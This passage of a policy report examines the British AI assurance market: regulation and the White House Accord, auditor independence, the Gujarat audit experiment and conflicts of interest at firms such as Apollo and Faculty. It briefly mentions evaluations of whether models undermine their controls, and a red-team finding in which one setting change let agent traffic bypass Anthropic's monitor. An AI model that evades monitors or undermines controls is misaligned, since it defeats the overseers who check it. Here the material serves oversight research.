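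Public bodies can create demand through their own rules, without a new law. Interviewees told Karner and colleagues that the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI was a useful starting point for discussions about assurance. But some officials see assurance as box-ticking, or assume that any system they buy has already been assured. Others prefer their existing internal processes, which one interviewee called "free resources".

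In 2024 DSIT planned to make AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment of how a company manages AI, part of public procurement. This might make more suppliers think about assurance, but they could complete the assessment without paying an outside firm.

### Whether buyers can recognise good assurance

The government says the quality of British assurance is "currently unclear". According to DSIT's 2024 report, the World Privacy Forum's 38% figure is the share of the tools the forum assessed that mention, recommend or use a problematic measure. The figure is therefore weaker evidence of bad quality than the roadmap suggests, and it doesn't show that 38% of the assurance on sale in Britain is harmful.

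Uncertainty about quality can shrink a market. Suppose 38% of audits were worthless and buyers couldn't tell which, while a good audit was worth £80,000 to the buyer and cost £50,000 to carry out. A buyer choosing at random would pay at most £49,600 (62% of £80,000), so good auditors would lose money and some would leave. The average audit would then be worse, and buyers would offer even less. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, with used cars as his example.

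Forcing companies to buy audits wouldn't solve this problem, because a company that must have an audit and can't judge its quality will probably choose a cheap one. Careful auditors need a recognised standard as well as customers, and Britain doesn't yet have one for most of this work. When the government published its roadmap in September 2025, no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued certificates of competence in AI assurance. UKAS was running a pilot for the bodies that certify how companies manage AI.

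### The law in December 2026

| Place | Who has to act | Date | Is an outside checker required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Companies with AI for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | Usually not |
| European Union | Makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI | 2 August 2028 | Often, under existing product rules |
| Britain | Nobody, as there is no general AI law | None | No |
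| United States | Six AI companies, under a voluntary accord | 31 December 2026 | Yes, but only as a pledge |

The EU's AI Act matters to British firms because it covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the uses that count as high-risk, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The rules for these uses were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by 16 months.

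One reason was a lack of technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the matching part of the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Until the rest appear, an assurance firm can't be sure which tests its customers will need.

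The delay is expensive for a start-up that was counting on those customers. A team costing £300,000 a year needs another £400,000 to survive for 16 months. Raposo, a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes to the Act were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only given itself more time. If so, the customers will still come, but late. Investors may reasonably worry about a second delay.

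The Act will also create limited work for outside auditors, because most companies with high-risk uses such as recruitment or credit scoring can assess their own systems. They may still buy software to help, which suits firms such as Holistic AI and Enzai better than firms that sell independent audits.

Britain is further from having a law. In November 2024 a member of Parliament asked the government how far legislation drives the assurance market. The minister's answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2024), gave no assessment and referred to planned rules for "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful systems. An expert quoted in *Where are we now with AI assurance*, published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, thought British regulation could emerge towards the end of 2025, but it didn't.

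Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has now indicated that a British AI bill should come after countries agree on principles. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20 group of large economies to reach a deal in 2027.

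A British law is therefore unlikely to bring assurance firms any customers before 2028. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government is also struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. If the government keeps to its earlier plan to cover only a handful of companies, the law would help Apollo much more than a firm that tests recruitment software.

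### The White House Accord

The newest demand for auditors comes from the United States, and no law requires it. Under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

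Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. However, the companies are not acting entirely freely. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force when they signed it, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

No British firm appears to have won work under the accord. Neither the Reuters report nor Stan's names an auditor, and no British firm seems to have announced an appointment by 6 December. Apollo is an obvious candidate, since it has tested OpenAI's models and planned an office in Washington.

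The contracts could be large by British standards. If each of the six companies paid £5 million a year, they would spend £30 million in total, or 44% of what Britain's 14 AI security specialists earn together. But very few firms can audit the most advanced models, so most British suppliers would gain nothing directly.

### Compliance follows the law and security follows attacks

Demand for compliance products depends heavily on the dates lawmakers set. Because the EU postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027, a company that has to meet them has little reason to buy software for that purpose two years early. New duties can also create many customers at once, so a compliance firm may grow quickly just before a deadline.

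AI Score is a partial exception. It reported fast growth in the first half of 2026, when Britain had no AI law and the EU was postponing its own. Managers may want to control how their staff use AI even when no law requires it.

Security firms don't depend on deadlines in this way. Mindgard and Geordie both raised their largest rounds in 2026, when the high-risk rules had not yet taken effect. This fits the idea that investors trust demand created by attacks more than demand created by law, although two funding rounds can't prove it.

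News of attacks doesn't always help these firms, though. Burnham told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry in November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Such an attack gives organisations a reason to buy ordinary cyber security, but not Mindgard's product unless they also fear attacks on their own AI systems.

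The UK cyber security industry grew large partly because customers feared attacks, but also because data protection law gave companies a reason to spend. The government says the industry contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy in 2019 and employed 43,000 full-time workers. Even DSIT's lower forecast would make AI assurance more than one and a half times as large as cyber security was in 2019, before allowing for inflation.

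Without a new law, venture capital can therefore probably support AI security firms and some compliance firms whose customers are already regulated. It is unlikely to support independent audits that mainly protect people other than the buyer, unless a government requires or pays for them. The accord may bring in some money for testing the most advanced models, but its pledges are voluntary and the companies can decide how much to spend on them.

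## Whether a paid checker can stay independent

The companies that signed the White House Accord choose their own auditors and will presumably pay them. A company that pays for a check may prefer a good result, and a checker that wants more work has a reason to give it one. That reason is stronger when the checker has few customers. If 100 customers each pay a checker the same amount, it loses 1% of its income when one leaves, whereas a checker that tests only the most advanced models might have five such customers and would lose 20%.

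*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

AI companies can influence their checkers through access as well as money, because they decide who gets access to a model and in what form. Researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Even a checker with other income may therefore want to stay on good terms with the company it checks.

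### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest experiment on this conflict took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit. The plants chose and paid their auditors. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants typically paid less than a proper audit would cost, which suggests that auditors often skipped some measurements.

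Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly moved half the plants in each region to a new system with four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
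- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the repeat readings showed them to be.

A 20% chance of a repeat visit is a stronger deterrent than it seems, because the risk accumulates across plants. An auditor who faked readings at five plants would have about a 67% chance of a repeat visit to at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁵).

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Reported pollution rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary), which is 50% to 70% of the average gap between the old auditors' readings and the repeat readings. Actual pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

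Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared each of these auditors' reports under the two systems. So the new terms changed how auditors behaved, and didn't just select more honest ones. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four together. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

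### How far the result applies to AI

Two good teams that test the same model for deception may get different answers, whereas two laboratories that test the same waste water should get similar ones. The deception result depends on the prompts each team writes, how long it searches and whether the model can distinguish the test from ordinary use. A disagreement wouldn't show that either team was dishonest, and paying evaluators to agree could lead them all to use the same narrow test.

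A second firm could repeat some AI checks, much as it could repeat a pollution reading. For example, it could count how often a recruitment tool rejects men and women from the same set of applications, or run the same altered images through a vision model. Repeat checks would therefore suit many compliance and security products better than they would suit research on scheming.

Gujarat's regulator could also fine or close a plant that broke the rules. Britain has no general AI law, so a developer might do nothing about a more honest report. The improvement in reporting is more likely to carry over to AI than the fall in pollution.

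### AI companies that buy evaluations

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is a company reviewing itself, and the second is a separate team under the same managers. The third is a separate organisation paid by the company it audits, as in most outside audits of algorithms today. The highest is an auditor that someone other than the audited company appoints and pays, with access rights it can enforce.

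Apollo Research is usually in the third group, and generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market rate. It refuses work where the fee depends on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. These rules stop a customer from paying for a particular result, but Apollo may still want the customer to hire it again.

Apollo now has a much closer relationship with one customer, OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the outside assessors in a pilot programme inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months there, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*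 (2026) says that OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the accord. So at least one firm from Britain has work connected with the accord, whether or not it also becomes OpenAI's external auditor.

The terms protect Apollo in some ways. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. However, it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

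OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the company's pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, also thinks the pilot falls short of the promise, though he welcomes the choice of assessors.

Evaluators sometimes publish unfavourable findings about the companies that invite them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitor. METR published the flaw, but a company that invites this scrutiny may be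 unusually willing to accept criticism.

Selling other products to the same company creates a further conflict of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. If OpenAI became a large customer for Watcher, Apollo would break that condition. Daniel Kokotajlo, Apollo's first mission director, signed the letter in a personal capacity.

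### AI companies that fund the Alignment Project

OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution to the Alignment Project creates a weaker conflict of interest. Most grant recipients aren't evaluating an OpenAI product. Contributions go into a shared fund, and a separate board chooses who receives grants. As in Gujarat, the people doing the work don't have to please one payer.

But OpenAI chose to contribute and could choose not to next time. At the project's average of £450,000 per grant, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 of the 60 projects. Officials planning another round would know this, and might avoid subjects that could embarrass a large contributor even if nobody asked them to. A rule that keeps contributors off the selection board wouldn't prevent that.

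AISI is in a more awkward position than the researchers because it also tests leading models and relies on developers for access to them. Losing access to OpenAI's models would damage AISI's work more than losing OpenAI's contribution, which wouldn't threaten its survival because the government funds it.

### The armed forces as payer

The Ministry of Defence has a better reason than a developer to want an honest test, because its own people may die if a system fails. When Advai helps the ministry compare suppliers' models, the suppliers can't fire Advai for giving them a bad score. This arrangement is close to the top grade in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, provided suppliers have to give Advai the access it needs.

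The conflict returns once the ministry has chosen a system. Officials who have spent years and large sums on a project may not welcome a report that it is unsafe, and a small firm may depend on those officials for its next contract. Because the ministry can object to publication, outsiders might never learn of the disagreement. A second team that reports to someone outside the project would help, even if its findings stayed secret.

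### Investors with shares on both sides

A conflict of interest could arise if a venture fund owns part of a checker and part of a company that the checker tests. This could happen with Lakestar, which has invested in both Mindgard and the military AI company Agon, though there is no sign that Mindgard tests Agon's models.

Suppose a fund owns 10% of a £30 million testing firm and 0.5% of a £100 billion AI developer, stakes worth £3 million and £500 million. If a critical report from the testing firm lowered the developer's value by 1%, the fund would lose £5 million, more than its whole stake in the testing firm. The fund could discourage such reports through a board seat or by declining to invest in the testing firm again.

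Apollo bars investment from the companies it evaluates but has published no rule about investors who own shares in those companies. A checker could publish a list of its large shareholders and any shares they hold in the companies it tests, and keep investors out of decisions about tests where they have a conflict of interest.

The prospect of a sale can also create a conflict of interest. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. Venture funds need to sell their shares eventually, and an AI developer may be the richest buyer. A testing firm that hopes for such an offer has reason to soften its criticism of AI developers long before it receives one.

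### Faculty's several customers

Faculty, a London company, shows how these conflicts can overlap. It won a £298,630 contract from AISI to model attacks on AI safeguards. Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* reports that Faculty had carried out tests for AISI since 2023 and held at least £26.6 million of government contracts. The safeguards contract is about 1% of that sum, so Faculty didn't depend on it.

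In January 2025, midway through that contract, the Guardian reported that Faculty was also developing AI for military drones. The evidence in *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (Jolly, 2025) included a statement from Faculty's partner Hadean, a British start-up, that Faculty had experience of putting AI models on drones. Their joint work included identifying subjects and tracking moving objects.

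Faculty's head of defence, Andrew van der Lem, told the European start-up news site Sifted that many people had "treated it as an advert". Faculty hadn't hidden its interest in defence. The House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2024) lists van der Lem as a witness for the company nearly a year before the story. But his answer doesn't address whether a company with so many interests should test AI for the government.

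Jolly also reported that Faculty resells AI models, notably OpenAI's. If its work for AISI covered those models, Faculty was helping to judge products it also sold. Being paid with public money doesn't remove that conflict, because the pressure comes from the checker's other business. The drone work is a smaller problem for independence. People may object to it on moral grounds, but it gives Faculty little reason to exaggerate how safe a chatbot is.

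The consultancy Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026. A large owner makes Faculty less dependent on any one contract, but it also brings more customers and suppliers whose interests could conflict with its testing. AISI would need to ask about the whole group's business with AI developers, not only Faculty's.

### What each remedy would fix

| Remedy | Conflict it removes or reduces | Conflict it leaves |
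|---|---|---|
| Independent board seats | Shareholders' pressure to put sales first | The firm still needs its customers |
| Public reports | A customer's power to bury a bad result | The customer may still control access and future work |
| Pooled payment | A customer's power to stop paying a critic | The customer may still refuse access |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient checker | The checker may have other business with the company |
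| Accreditation | Little, unless someone repeats the checks | Most pressure from payers and owners |
| Apollo's principles for embedded evaluators | The choice of a convenient question | Payment and the hope of further work |

Board seats protect a checker's independence least when their holders are in a minority. Apollo's mission directors have a third of the votes, so they can object to a decision but can't block it without support from other directors.

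Public reporting depends on who controls the final text. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control. Developers could remove only sensitive information, and evaluators would say whether the removals mattered. Serious unresolved problems would go to the developer's board or another oversight body.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but is harder to justify for a finding about poor management. Any delay needs a fixed end date so that the company can't use it to block publication.

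A pooled fund would protect critics better than direct payment from developers. If six developers each paid £5 million into the fund and one left after a bad report, the fund would lose a sixth of its money, and all the evaluators would share the loss. Under direct payment, the evaluator that wrote the report would lose the whole £5 million. A compulsory levy would stop developers from leaving, but it would need a law.

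The government could collect that money without doing the testing itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that using private auditors avoids relying entirely on the state for technical expertise and speed.

Random assignment would be difficult while so few firms can do this work. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, so it couldn't simply replace Apollo. A pool could instead assign second checks at random among firms with similar skills. The AI Evaluator Forum suggests using several evaluators and letting them publish their disagreements, which would give readers some of the benefit of Gujarat's repeat readings.

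The second check should also use different tools. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of flaws will get past both. If they rely on the same model and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% will get past both, even if their funding is independent.

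The warning from Gujarat applies most clearly to accreditation, because the auditors who filed the false reports there were certified. A British certificate of competence would help buyers avoid bad firms, but the accreditation body would also have to repeat some tests and withdraw certificates from firms that mislead people.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. In the OpenAI pilot, for instance, one claim is that training didn't encourage models to undermine their controls. Agreeing on the claims in advance makes it harder to test something easy and present the result as general reassurance, but a developer that dislikes the results can still hire another evaluator next time. Apollo sells this kind of evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in developers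 adopting the principles.
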